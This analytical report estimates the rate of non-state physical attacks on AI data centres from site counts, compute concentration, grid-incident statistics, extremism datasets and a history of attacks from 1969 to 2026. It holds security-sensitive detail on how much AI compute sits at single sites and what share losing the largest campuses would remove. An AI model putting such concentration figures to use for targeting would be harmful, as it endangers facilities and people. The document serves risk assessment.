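# How likely are non-state physical attacks on AI data centres?

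## What is being estimated, and how

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of networked computers. Companies have used them for decades to host websites, email and bank records, but the newest and largest mainly train and run artificial intelligence models. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Running the model to produce answers is called inference. Both need very large numbers of specialised chips, which together use about as much electricity as a city. AI compute infrastructure consists of these data centres, the chips inside them and their dedicated power supply.

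Many communities oppose AI data centres over electricity, water and land, through permit hearings, moratoriums and legislation. A much smaller number of people have turned to violence. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report, 61% of the professionals in one survey named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40% in 2024. The survey measures concern, but not the two quantities at issue here, which are how often people who aren't acting for a government attack AI data centres and how much computing they destroy when they do.

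### What counts as a physical attack

A physical attack on AI compute infrastructure is the use of force or hands-on tampering intended to damage, destroy or disable it. Attacks with fire, guns, explosives, drones or hammers all qualify.

The American Security Project uses a wider definition, in which an attacker exploits physical access to cause "theft, espionage, or localized damage". That breadth suits a security manager, who has to keep out both thieves and arsonists, but it is unsuited to estimating lost computing. A spy wants the machines to keep running, and a stolen chip usually goes on working for somebody else. Counting theft and espionage would therefore raise the number of incidents but barely change the amount of compute lost.

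The estimate also excludes cyberattacks, even those that do as much harm as a fire. The American Security Project notes that in 2024 hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed to have "virtually destroyed" a data centre that served Russian military, energy and telecommunications operators. Such attacks are a poor guide to how often people attack data centres in person.

Lawful protest, lawsuits and planning objections do not count as attacks. Neither does peacefully occupying a site, although this is often trespass and can lead to arrests. It becomes an attack if an occupier starts breaking equipment. Published sources sometimes fail to separate protesters from attackers. The American Security Project, for example, attributes homemade explosives to "protesters and anti-AI groups", but a person who throws an explosive is an attacker, even if they have also joined protests.

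Construction sites are the most important borderline case, because so many data centres are still unfinished and local opposition tends to peak before they open. A half-built data centre has no working chips, so burning it only delays future compute, and the attack should be counted at the lower levels of severity. An estimate that includes these attacks must also include unfinished sites among the targets, or the rate will be too high.

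An attack on a public substation that supplies a data centre along with thousands of other customers counts as an attack on the data centre only if the attacker was targeting it. Violence against an AI company's office or an executive's home is serious, but it is excluded because it removes no compute. A threat with no sign of preparation does not count as a plot. Data centres that run no AI are strictly outside the definition, but they are used as the nearest comparison because almost all recorded cases involve them and an attacker may not know or care about the difference.

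### Who is behind it

*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper from the think tank Brookings, names foreign intelligence services, non-state actors and insiders as threats to AI sites. A non-state actor is a person or group that no government directs or pays, such as a lone extremist or an insurgent movement. States act through their own forces, as Iran did in March 2026 when its drones damaged three Amazon cloud facilities in the Middle East. Insiders are people, such as employees or contractors, who misuse their authorised access.

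An estimate needs a fourth category for proxies, the people or groups who carry out sabotage for a government, often for pay. Police may take months to tell a hired arsonist from one acting out of conviction. The two need to be forecast differently because the number of hired arsonists depends on a government's budget and current quarrels, while the number acting out of conviction depends on what people believe and how angry they are.

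The categories overlap, but each case should be counted only once. The simplest rule is to classify an attack by who initiated it. An employee whom a foreign service pays to wreck equipment is both an insider and a proxy, and counts as a proxy. An employee who does the same thing out of private grievance or ideology counts as an insider. Armed movements with a foreign sponsor are harder to classify. On a strict reading, a movement that depends on a government's money is not a non-state actor even when it picks its own targets, which would exclude many insurgencies. A workable compromise is to ask whether the government directed or paid for the particular attack. Unsolved attacks fit no category, so the best an analyst can do is give a range, with a low figure that excludes them and a high figure that includes them.

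### How many sites there are

No government keeps a register of the world's data centres, so every total depends on who did the counting. The usual starting point is Data Center Map, an industry database dating from 2007. In March 2026 its *Data Centers* page listed 11,102 sites in 174 countries, including 4,088 in the United States. According to its *About our Data* page, the database includes planned sites as well as working ones, requires each site to have at least ten cabinets (the racks that hold servers), and has limited coverage of corporate and government facilities.

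Seets and Radde (2026) separated planned sites from operating ones in the same database for a Pew Research Center analysis, *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*. They found more than 3,000 operating data centres in the United States and more than 1,500 in development. Their regional figures add up to about 4,600, roughly 500 more than Data Center Map's own total, probably because they included land that companies have bought for data centres but not yet made plans for.

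A larger US figure, 5,427, is almost certainly a count of all data centres, not just those used for AI. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the institute's yearly AI Index, prints it under a heading about AI data centres. But Bett (2026), in *Countries that have the most data centres*, gives the same number, credits it to the statistics company Statista, and describes facilities that store and process data of every kind. Using it as a count of AI sites would overstate their number at least fiftyfold.

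Two better counts cover the large sites. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, counts the large data centres of "hyperscale" operators, the biggest cloud and internet companies. Its *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) put the worldwide total at 1,297. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses satellite images and building permits to track sites that run hardware specialised for AI. In late November 2026 it was tracking 99 such sites, most in the United States.

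| Source | What it counts | World | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Map, March 2026 | Sites of ten cabinets or more, planned ones included | 11,102 | 4,088 |
| Seets and Radde, February 2026 | Operating sites in the same database | – | over 3,000 |
| Bett, May 2026 | Data centres of all kinds | – | 5,427 |
| Synergy Research Group, third quarter of 2025 | Large sites of the hyperscale operators | 1,297 | – |
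| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Large AI sites | 99 | most of them |

Epoch's count of 99 sites is the closest available figure for the number of AI campuses, the very large sites that companies build mainly for AI and that draw hundreds of megawatts or more. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a US site is listed if its computing hardware will draw roughly 100 megawatts once complete, the threshold is lower abroad, and smaller sites are hard to find. Some of the 99 draw under 50 megawatts today. The number of AI campuses in operation is therefore smaller, perhaps a few dozen.

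### How concentrated the compute is

Compute can be concentrated in a region, a company or a building, and these are easy to confuse. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) found that twenty states or metropolitan areas have 60% of the world's hyperscale capacity, and that Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing together have 17%. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The company figure matters for a group with a grudge against one firm, but it overstates what a single attack could reach, since each of these firms spreads its chips over many places.

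The share of compute at a single site limits the damage one attack can do. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated on its *AI data centers* page that the 86 sites it then tracked held 44% of global AI compute. Power capacity is spread unevenly across the sites. In the November figures, the computing hardware at the five largest can draw 4.4 gigawatts, about 28% of the 15.7 gigawatts for all 99 sites.

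Analysts measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI puts the largest site at about 1.5 million of them. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch expects the stock to triple in 2026, as it did in 2025. If it does, losing the largest site would remove about 3% of the world's AI compute, and losing the five largest would remove about a tenth.

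Frontier compute, meaning the compute that the leading developers use, is a smaller pool. According to the same newsletter, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that still holds, one site that served only those developers could be 6% of frontier compute or more. This figure is very uncertain because outsiders cannot see how Google and Meta divide their chips between research and everything else. For Google DeepMind alone, Epoch AI gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A single developer's compute can be far more concentrated. At the end of 2025, one of the five had around 500,000 H100-equivalents at one campus, out of a total that Epoch AI puts at a million or more.

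All of this goes out of date quickly. The largest AI site in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since then, so a site that would have been the world's largest two years ago is now ordinary.

### Base rates and exposure

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined group of cases over a defined time. If a street of 500 houses has had ten burglaries in five years, the base rate is ten per 2,500 house-years, or 0.4% per house per year. Someone moving in should start from 0.4% and then adjust for what they know about their own house, such as a broken lock on the back door.

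For data centres, exposure is measured in site-years instead of house-years, and is the number of sites multiplied by the years they were at risk. The expected number of attacks depends heavily on which group of sites is counted. At a rate of one attack per 1,000 site-years, a round number used only for illustration, there would be about eleven attacks a year across everything in Data Center Map, three a year across the operating sites in the United States, and one every ten years across Epoch's 99 AI sites. The number of sites also depends on how campuses are counted, because an operator may market four buildings as one data centre or as four.

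It is also unclear whether the number of attacks grows with the number of sites. It should if every new data centre angers new neighbours. But if a fixed number of violent people are looking for a target, doubling the number of sites halves the rate per site and leaves the yearly total unchanged. An AI campus is also far more conspicuous than a server room in an office park, so it probably attracts more than an average share of attacks.

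The numerator, the count of incidents, is also unreliable because US law does not require operators to report physical intrusions. The American Security Project notes that agencies and the public rarely hear of them. The missing incidents are probably mostly small ones, since an operator could conceal a broken fence but could hardly conceal a month-long shutdown of a whole campus.

### From attempts to loss

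Engineers and insurers handle rare, costly events by estimating the loss in an average year. Esparza, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk*, took this approach to US data centres and natural disasters, using an index from the Federal Emergency Management Agency that rests on the expected annual loss from earthquakes, hurricanes, floods and the like. Attacks fit the same frame with one addition. Nobody can arrest a hurricane, but police do stop plots, so the chain needs a term for that:

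**expected loss per year = attempts per year × share not foiled × share that cause damage × loss per damaging attack**

*Attempts per year* counts every attack carried out and every plot, meaning planned violence with evidence of preparation, even if it never went ahead. The *share not foiled* is the fraction of attempts that the authorities or others do not stop beforehand. The *share that cause damage* is the fraction of those remaining attacks that break something or interrupt service, since many do neither. The *loss per damaging attack* is the computing capacity lost multiplied by how long it is lost. If 100,000 H100-equivalents are offline for a tenth of a year, the loss is 10,000 H100-equivalent-years.

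That last factor is an average, which can be misleading. If ninety-nine attacks each cause a few hours of downtime at a small site and the hundredth destroys a campus, the hundredth accounts for nearly all of the average, and a record of only fifty attacks will probably not include it. Multiplying the average factors also assumes they are unrelated. This overstates the loss if the groups able to do the most harm are also the ones police catch most often, and understates it if those groups are the best at hiding.

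### Four levels of severity

Expected loss combines likelihood and severity in a single number, but most people who ask about attacks want a probability. To give one, we have to say how bad an attack must be to count. We use four levels of severity, each including those above it, so a level 4 event also counts at levels 1, 2 and 3.

The rates in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. In this example, there are twenty attempts a year and half are foiled. A fifth of the remaining ten cause damage, and far fewer do anything worse. If attacks occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−λ).

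| Level | Event | Invented rate per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any physical attack on a site | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | An attack that causes damage or lost service | 2 | 86% |
| 3 | A site out for more than a week | 0.1 | 10% |
| 4 | A large share of frontier AI compute lost for a month or more | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The same facts therefore support both "almost certain" and "one in a thousand", depending on the level, so a headline that leaves out the level could mean either. These figures also assume that attacks are independent, but attackers copy one another. When attacks cluster, the same average rate gives more quiet years and a few much worse ones.

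Level 3 does not depend on a site's size, so a ten-cabinet server room that closes for eight days meets it, while a campus that loses half its chips for six days does not. This is one reason to include the expected loss alongside the probabilities.

Unlike the other levels, level 4 would probably require serious damage at several of the largest sites within the same month. The largest site has about 3% of the world's AI compute and perhaps 6% of frontier compute, so even the complete loss of one campus might not count as "a large share". Base rates help least at this level, because frontier compute has existed at its present scale for only a few years.

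## How often non-state groups attack infrastructure

Attacks on data centres are too few to give a reliable rate on their own. Attacks on other infrastructure, such as power lines, pipelines and railways, are far more common. Researchers have counted them for decades, but their totals vary widely. Two careful counts of extremist violence against US infrastructure, covering nearly the same years, differ by a factor of ten.

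### Two counts of the same country

The larger count comes from the Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of non-state attacks since 1970 that University of Maryland researchers compile mostly from news reports. In *Terrorist Attacks Targeting Critical Infrastructure in the United States, 1970-2015*, Miller (2016) classified 2,055 of the 2,723 US attacks, or 75%, as attacks on critical infrastructure, an average of about 45 a year.

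The smaller count comes from a dataset published in March 2026 that draws on terrorism databases, federal reports and court files. It contains 194 attacks and plots from 1970 to mid-2025, or 3.5 a year. Environmental and animal-rights extremists account for 142 of them, and far-right and anti-government extremists for the other 52. Some in the second group are accelerationists, who believe in using violence to hasten the collapse of society.

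Most of the gap comes from the definition of "infrastructure". Miller uses the Department of Homeland Security's list of sixteen critical sectors, which includes shops, hotels, government offices, banks, police officers and military recruiting stations. At least 95% of the 281 attacks on healthcare were against abortion clinics or their staff. Counting only the sectors that most people would think of as infrastructure (energy, transport, communications, water, chemicals, information technology, nuclear sites and dams) reduces the total from 2,055 to 240, or about five a year.

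That looks close to 194, but the agreement is mostly a coincidence, because the two lists contain largely different events. The 2026 dataset also includes arson at commercial and industrial sites with some link to an extremist's grievance, such as timber company offices and car dealerships. It excludes attackers outside its two ideological families. This matters most for the 1970s, for which it has only three cases. Miller has 109 attacks on the energy sector alone, 70% of them in that decade. The most active group was the New World Liberation Front, a far-left organisation that bombed energy targets more than twenty times, mainly the property of a Californian utility. Its members were neither environmentalists nor on the far right, so a reader who relied on the 2026 dataset would conclude that Americans rarely attacked infrastructure before 1980.

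The treatment of plots has the opposite effect. Under an informal "out the door" rule, the Global Terrorism Database includes an attack only if the attackers set off to carry it out. If their bomb then fails to explode, the database records the attack as unsuccessful, but it leaves out conspiracies that police break up at the planning stage. The 2026 dataset includes foiled plots, which its compiler found mainly in indictments, plea agreements and sentencing papers. The gap between the two counts is therefore wider than tenfold for completed attacks alone.

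The counts also differ in how much must be known about an attack's motive. The Global Terrorism Database includes an act only if it is intentional, violent and committed by a non-state actor, and meets two of three further criteria: it has a political, economic, religious or social goal; it is intended to coerce or send a message to a wider audience; its target is one that the laws of war would protect. An unsolved bombing can meet these criteria, and Miller includes the doubtful cases. For a quarter of the energy attacks, news reports didn't mention who was responsible. The 2026 dataset requires evidence of an ideological motive, so many unsolved attacks must be missing from it.

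For data centres, the energy figures are probably the most useful part of the larger count. Attacks on energy sites targeted property and killed nobody in 46 years, and a data centre is more like these industrial sites than like a restaurant or a clinic. The attacks averaged 2.4 a year over the whole period, but only about one every three years after 2000. The information technology sector, which includes data centres, had five attacks in 46 years.

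### What utilities report

Official statistics on the US power grid give much higher numbers because they count incidents whether or not anyone has established a motive. Electric companies must report emergency incidents and disturbances to the Department of Energy, and for 2022 they reported 163 physical incidents. According to Axios' *Attacks on power grid raise alarm among top officials* (2023), these were 80 cases of vandalism, 57 of suspicious activity, 25 physical attacks and one act of sabotage. Suspicious activity can mean that someone photographed equipment or that a drone approached a facility. Only 26 of the incidents were attacks in the ordinary sense, although all 163 are often described as attacks. Some of the vandalism surely did damage too.

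It is unknown how many of the 26 incidents extremists carried out, and the department does not track how many lead to a prosecution. Two cases show that guesses about motive could easily be wrong. In early December 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina left 45,000 people without power for four days, and commentators widely blamed the far right. As of March 2026 the police had arrested nobody. Later in December 2022, two men damaged substations near Tacoma, Washington, in what also looked like extremism at the time. Both pleaded guilty, and one told investigators that they had wanted a blackout so that they could burgle a business.

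The numbers have kept rising since. *Tensions at home and abroad pose growing threat to US grid* (Morehouse, 2024) reported 185 incidents for 2023, a record and twice the figure for 2021. *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023), by the advocacy group Secure the Grid Coalition, uses the same federal reports to cover a longer period. It lists at least 919 "physical attacks" between January 2010 and August 2022, about 73 a year. "Attacks" is almost certainly too strong a word, since a total that large must include a lot of vandalism and suspicious activity.

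Newer figures are regional. WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western grid, recorded 220 incidents there in 2024, up from 107 in 2023 (*State of the Interconnection 2025*, 2025). The 2024 figure is higher than the 2023 total for the whole country, but WECC attributes the increase largely to a single company that reported many more minor incidents than before. In Texas, the number of physical security events fell in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). Most were intrusions at substations and thefts of copper. The more unusual events included gunshot damage to a transformer at a wind farm, and several people arriving at a solar site for jobs that did not exist, apparently after a fraudster had offered them.

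Morehouse reports that utilities sent more than 2,800 physical security reports to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center in 2023, over 1,000 more than the year before. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the grid's standards body, runs the center to collect security reports for the industry. About 3% of such incidents have any effect on the grid.

Experts disagree about how much of the increase is real. Security experts whom Morehouse consulted link it to the growth of domestic extremism. NERC's spokesperson attributed the jump in the industry figure largely to better information sharing and said that it did not necessarily mean more risk. That explanation is plausible for the clearing house's figures, because reporting to it is voluntary, as its chief executive told Congress in Ball (2025), *Testimony of Michael Ball*. It is less plausible for the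 federal figures, because companies must file those reports, although the western figures for 2024 show that one company's reporting habits can double even a mandatory count. Extremist plotting against the grid probably did increase after 2020, since court cases are independent evidence of it, but the incident totals probably overstate the increase. Ball also told Congress that the clearing house knew of no specific, credible and imminent threat to the grid in December 2025.

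### Attacks come in waves

The 2026 dataset shows two waves of attacks, with different people behind each. The last column of the table gives the total a forecaster would have predicted at the start of each period by assuming the average rate of all earlier years would continue.

| Period | Environmental and animal-rights | Far-right, anti-government and accelerationist | Total | Prediction from earlier average |
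|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 3 | 0 | 3 | – |
| 1980s | 17 | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| 1990s | 60 | 3 | 63 | 12 |
| 2000s | 45 | 1 | 46 | 29 |
| 2010s | 10 | 14 | 24 | 33 |
| 2020 to mid-2025 | 7 | 31 | 38 | 17 |

Four of the five predictions were too low, those for the 1980s and 1990s by a factor of more than five. Part of the error arises because public records of foiled plots are much thinner for the early decades. The forecast for the 2010s was the closest, but because two changes it missed offset each other. The environmental wave had collapsed, and more than half of the decade's cases came from a movement that had produced only seven in the previous forty years.

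The Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front carried out most of the first wave. They were loose networks of small cells that burned and bombed property to stop practices such as logging and animal testing. Their best-known attack was an arson at the Vail ski resort in Colorado in October 1998, which caused about $12 million of damage. The wave peaked between 1998 and 2001 and declined after 2005, around the time that an FBI investigation called Operation Backfire broke up the main cell in the Pacific Northwest. The arrests probably contributed to the decline, but it is hard to show by how much.

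Counts of this one wave differ as much as the national totals do. James Jarboe, then head of the FBI's domestic terrorism section, told Congress in 2002 that the two networks had committed more than 600 criminal acts since 1996, a count that includes acts as minor as vandalism. Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, in a 2013 study for the Department of Homeland Security, counted 239 bombings and arsons by environmental and animal-rights extremists from 1995 to 2010. The 2026 dataset, which includes only cases that meet its test for infrastructure, has 105 for the 1990s and 2000s combined. Depending on which acts are counted, the rate for the same movement in roughly the same years is about 100, 15 or 5 a year.

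Other campaigns have ended just as abruptly. In Miller's figures, opponents of the Vietnam War and other attackers hit military targets 67 times in 1970, 32 times in 1971, three times in 1972 and not at all in 1973. Nearly three-quarters of the attacks on healthcare happened between 1984 and 1997. Attackers hit banks and other financial targets 222 times between 1970 and 2002, and not once in the following thirteen years. Across all sectors, the five years from 1970 to 1974 account for 34% of the attacks in a 46-year record. The rate was about 140 a year in that period and about 33 a year afterwards, so the overall average of 45 a year describes neither period well.

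If attacks on financial targets had come independently at their average rate of 4.8 a year, the chance of a year with none would have been e^(−4.8), or about 0.8%. Thirteen such years in a row would be next to impossible, so the underlying rate must have changed. A formula that assumes a constant rate will give far too narrow a range.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a type of target suffers 16 attacks a year during waves, which occupy a fifth of the time, and one a year otherwise. The long-run average is four a year. If attacks came at a constant rate of four a year, a year without any would occur about once in 55 years. With waves, about three years in ten have no attacks. Someone who looked only at a quiet period might conclude that the threat had gone, while someone who looked only at a wave would overestimate the long-run rate by a factor of four.

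European figures also vary widely from year to year. Europol, the European Union's police agency, publishes the number of completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks that member states report each year. For left-wing and anarchist attacks, which are often arson against property, the totals were one in 2021, 18 in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 21 in 2024, a mean of 18. If the attacks were independent and the rate steady, about 95% of years should fall between 10 and 27, but 2021 and 2023 fall outside that range. The figures cover every kind of target, so the number against infrastructure is smaller. They may also leave out some attacks, because each government decides what to report as terrorism, and an arson that one country reports may be an ordinary political crime in another.

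Because attacks come in waves, a forecast about data centres depends heavily on the period it is based on. The 2026 dataset shows an average of 3.5 cases a year since 1970, but 6.9 a year since 2020. The recent figure is the better guide to the next year or two, because a wave usually lasts several years. The record gives little reason to trust either figure for a forecast ten years out. A future wave might come from a movement that is tiny today, as the far-right one was in 2005, or a few arrests might end the present wave.

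### Insurgencies

Armed movements fighting a civil war attack infrastructure far more often than extremists in a country at peace. Swiss researchers built the broadest record, the Energy Infrastructure Attack Database, which covers attacks by non-state groups on oil, gas and electricity targets worldwide. Giroux, Burgherr and Melkunaite, who introduced it in 2013, found nearly 400 attacks a year in the decade to 2011, up from well under 200 a year before 1999.

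A few conflicts account for a large share of such attacks. In Colombia, left-wing guerrillas attacked a single oil pipeline, the Caño Limón–Coveñas line, about 170 times in 2001, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Miller records fewer attacks than that on the entire American energy sector in 46 years. In Iraq, after the American invasion, the Institute for the Analysis of Global Security listed more than 450 attacks on pipelines, oil installations and oil workers between mid-2003 and early 2008, or about a hundred a year.

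Insurgent campaigns also come in waves, and political decisions can start or end them. Attacks on the Colombian pipeline fell to fewer than twenty in 2004, after the army, with American help, stationed more troops along the route. In the Niger Delta, militants who wanted a larger share of the region's oil wealth attacked pipelines and platforms from 2006 until the government offered an amnesty in 2009. When a new president reduced the amnesty payments, another group, the Niger Delta Avengers, began a new campaign in 2016 that helped reduce Nigeria's oil output by roughly a third within months.

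These rates don't apply to a data centre in Virginia. Insurgents live near their targets, have weapons and experience, and operate where the police are weak. A pipeline that runs for hundreds of kilometres is also very different from a building. The insurgent record matters for AI only where companies build in or near a conflict. At present that is a small part of the total, since most of the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States. The most likely exception is the Gulf, where companies are building large AI sites within range of the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that Iran arms and that attacked a fuel depot in Abu Dhabi in January 2022. Under the rule set out earlier, whether the Houthis count as a non-state actor depends on whether Iran directed or paid for the attack.

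### A rate per substation

The incident totals become comparable with data centres only after dividing by exposure. The United States has roughly 55,000 transmission substations, the sites where equipment changes the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances. In one year they add up to 55,000 site-years. If all 163 incidents of 2022 happened at substations, the rate was

163 ÷ 55,000 ≈ 0.003 per site-year,

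or three incidents per 1,000 substations a year. An average substation would wait more than 300 years for one.

The answer depends almost entirely on which incidents go on top. The table uses the same 55,000 substations throughout.

| What counts as an incident | Incidents per year | Per 1,000 site-years | One per substation every |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports to the industry clearing house, 2023 | 2,800 | 51 | 20 years |
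| All physical incidents in federal reports, 2022 | 163 | 3.0 | 340 years |
| Vandalism, physical attacks and sabotage, 2022 | 106 | 1.9 | 520 years |
| Physical attacks and sabotage, 2022 | 26 | 0.5 | 2,100 years |
| Extremist attacks and plots, 2020 to mid-2025 | 6.9 | 0.13 | 8,000 years |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of about 400. Each could reasonably be called "the rate of physical incidents on the grid", but they count different things. The top two rows include trespassers, photographers and copper thieves as well as attackers, so the best estimate for attacks of any motive is between 0.5 and 1.9 per 1,000 site-years, depending on how much of the vandalism was serious. The rate of ideological attacks is at most 0.13 per 1,000 site-years, because the 6.9 cases a year include plots that police stopped and targets that were not substations.

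The incident and substation counts are both approximate. Utilities report incidents at power lines and wind farms as well as substations, so some of the 163 incidents happened at other sites. The clearing house also covers Canada and part of Mexico, whose substations are not included in the 55,000. Broader inventories that include smaller local substations list more than 70,000 sites, and using one would lower every rate by a fifth or more. All of these corrections are much smaller than the 400-fold difference between the rows.

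If data centres faced the same rate of attacks and plots per site as substations, the 4,088 American sites in Data Center Map would see two to eight attacks a year from all motives, and an ideological attack or plot about once every two years. The 99 large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks would see an attack of any kind roughly once every five to twenty years, and an ideological attack or plot about once every 80 years. The true figures may be higher, because AI campuses are conspicuous and have opponents of their own, whereas few people resent substations. Or they may be lower, because many people who plot against the grid want a blackout, and attacking a data centre would not cause one. It is unclear from the substation figures which effect is larger.

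## Attacks and plots against computing sites since the 1960s

The public record contains one proven extremist attack or plot against an American data centre since the start of 2020, a plot that the FBI stopped in 2021. There would have been three or four if extremists had targeted data centres as often as they target substations. The cases gathered here include 23 attacks worldwide since 1969, 20 of them in Italy and France before 1984.

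The list includes cases where someone not acting for a government attacked, planned to attack or threatened a place that held computers, or that a company was building to hold them. For the 1970s and 1980s this includes the offices of computer companies, because the machines were kept there. Damage to an AI company's office today appears in the table below but not in the totals. The list excludes strikes by states, which have begun to hit data centres in wartime, as CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) describes.

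### Computer centres as targets, 1969 to 1984

The earliest case began in early 1969, when students at Sir George Williams University in Montreal occupied the computer centre to protest the university's handling of racism complaints against a lecturer. The occupation ended in February with smashed machines and a fire, causing about two million Canadian dollars in damage. Accounts differ over who lit the fire, but the case counts as an attack because of the smashed equipment. The destruction of the computer puts it at level 3, which means the site was out of action for more than a week.

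The totals leave out the most famous bombing of those years because it wasn't aimed at computers. On 24 August 1970, a group opposed to the Vietnam War set off a bomb outside Sterling Hall at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, killing Robert Fassnacht, a physicist, and injuring three other people. They were targeting the Army Mathematics Research Center, a group of about 45 mathematicians on three floors of the building, because of its work for the Army. The bomb damaged 26 nearby buildings and cost the university more than $2.1 million, but it did little damage to the centre. What happened is not in doubt, and three of the bombers went to prison.

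The Italian attacks are much harder to check. *Computer Sites* (Campbell, 1988), an article for security managers, reported that the Red Brigades, a far-left armed group, had bombed at least ten computer centres between 1976 and 1978. *Shift Toward Information Warfare Across the Conflict Spectrum* (Littleton, 1995), part of a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, attributes 27 attacks on electronics, computing and weapons companies during the 1970s to the same group. Both figures could be right, since Littleton's includes arms companies. Several armed groups were active in Italy at the time, and writers in English may have credited the Red Brigades, the best known, with other groups' attacks. The table groups Campbell's ten bombings together at level 2 because a bombing nearly always damages something, although some may have closed a centre for more than a week.

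In France, a group called CLODO carried out ten attacks between April 1980 and December 1983, mostly around Toulouse. Its initials stood for a committee for the liquidation or subversion of computers. Seven of the attacks were in 1980, against computer makers, a software company and an insurer. Two of those seven, both at the same company's offices near Paris, failed.

After two years without an attack, CLODO bombed the computer centre of the prefecture of Haute-Garonne, the French state's local administration, in January 1983. The bombing caused about 30 million francs of damage, roughly thirty times the estimate for the group's 1980 fire at the offices of the British computer company ICL. In October it burned part of the Toulouse offices of Sperry, an American manufacturer. In December it vandalised a building belonging to NCR, another American manufacturer, and then stopped its attacks.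 The prefecture bombing may belong at level 3, since damage on that scale suggests that repairs took a long time.

CLODO did not seriously hurt anyone. According to Littleton, the group told the press that its members worked in data processing. If so, some of the attackers may have been insiders, but this is impossible to confirm because the police never identified a member. Tréguer's *Résister aux sociétés de contrôle, subvertir l'informatique dominante* (2019) places CLODO alongside hackers such as Germany's Chaos Computer Club, as technically skilled people who opposed the way governments and companies were computerising society.

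Littleton also describes four bombings from 1984. The Fighting Communist Cells, a Belgian group, bombed offices of Honeywell, Litton and Motorola, and the United Freedom Front bombed IBM's offices in White Plains, New York. Littleton calls computers prime targets in the Belgian attacks, but this is doubtful because all three companies also supplied armed forces. The United Freedom Front objected to IBM's business with South Africa. The totals exclude all four bombings because the groups seem to have targeted the companies rather than their computers. The totals also exclude a 1985 attack on Japan's railways, which disabled computer-controlled trains and delayed 6.5 million commuters, because the target was transport.

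### Telehouse, Amazon and xAI

The list has no other case from before 2007, when British newspapers reported that a cell linked to al-Qaeda had planned to attack Telehouse Europe, a London site that houses a major internet hub. The reports suggested that the plotters might have meant to use explosives. *Media and communications* (2026), a threat assessment from Pool Re, which reinsures British insurers against terrorism, concludes that the exact nature of the plot is still unclear. The list includes it as an alleged plot, but it would be reasonable to leave it out.

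The Amazon plot is the only one on the list that a court has confirmed. In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, who had tried to get a bomb from an undercover officer for an attack on an Amazon data centre in Ashburn, Virginia. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison that October. He had hoped to knock out about 70% of the internet, which no attack on a single building could have done.

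In February 2025, prosecutors charged a 25-year-old man with an act of terrorism for allegedly threatening to burn down a data centre in Memphis belonging to xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded. The man's motive is unclear.

Pool Re presents five incidents, including these three, as evidence that terrorists have had the intent and the capability to attack "data centres and related infrastructure". The other two, a plot against Maryland's power grid and a 2013 shooting at a Californian substation, concern the grid rather than data centres. Of these three, one was a threat and another was a plot of uncertain nature. The third, Pendley's plot, showed intent more than capability, because he tried to get the bomb from an undercover FBI employee.

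### Meudon and the events of 2026

In November 2025, an anarchist cell set fire to a construction site in Meudon, near Paris, where Equinix, a data-centre company, was building a facility for AI training. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, reports that the cell claimed responsibility and accused Equinix of complicity in surveillance and war. The fire is the first attack in the totals since 1983. The project is called the Artificial Intelligence Campus, but the name alone isn't enough to count it among the sites that draw hundreds of megawatts. The fire is rated level 2 on the assumption that arson does some damage.

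The next attack in the totals is the hardest to classify. In mid-July 2026, members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with chemicals at a data centre that Microsoft was building in Amsterdam. *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), a briefing from the Soufan Center, an American security research group, treats the action as a sign of escalation. The stated purpose was to weaken the building's concrete and steel, according to *Экоактивисты забросали кислотными «бомбочками» строящийся ЦОД Microsoft в Нидерландах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews. The action therefore counts as an attack under the definition used here, which depends on an intention to damage. Many people would call it vandalism, and it is very unlikely that the balloons did much to a concrete building. It is classed as level 1.

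AFP's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026) reports that on 6 November several hundred activists occupied the site in Amsterdam, in response to a call for two days of protest across Europe. Unlike the July action, this occupation doesn't count as an attack.

In the September laboratory attack, about ten people vandalised the Montreal offices of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and another AI company's building nearby, smashing windows and spraying graffiti. Police described broken windows and graffiti, not the wrecked interior that the title of Wilkins (2026), *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, suggests. Officers questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions. One slogan called for people to burn data centres, which may indicate the group's sympathies, but the buildings attacked were offices.

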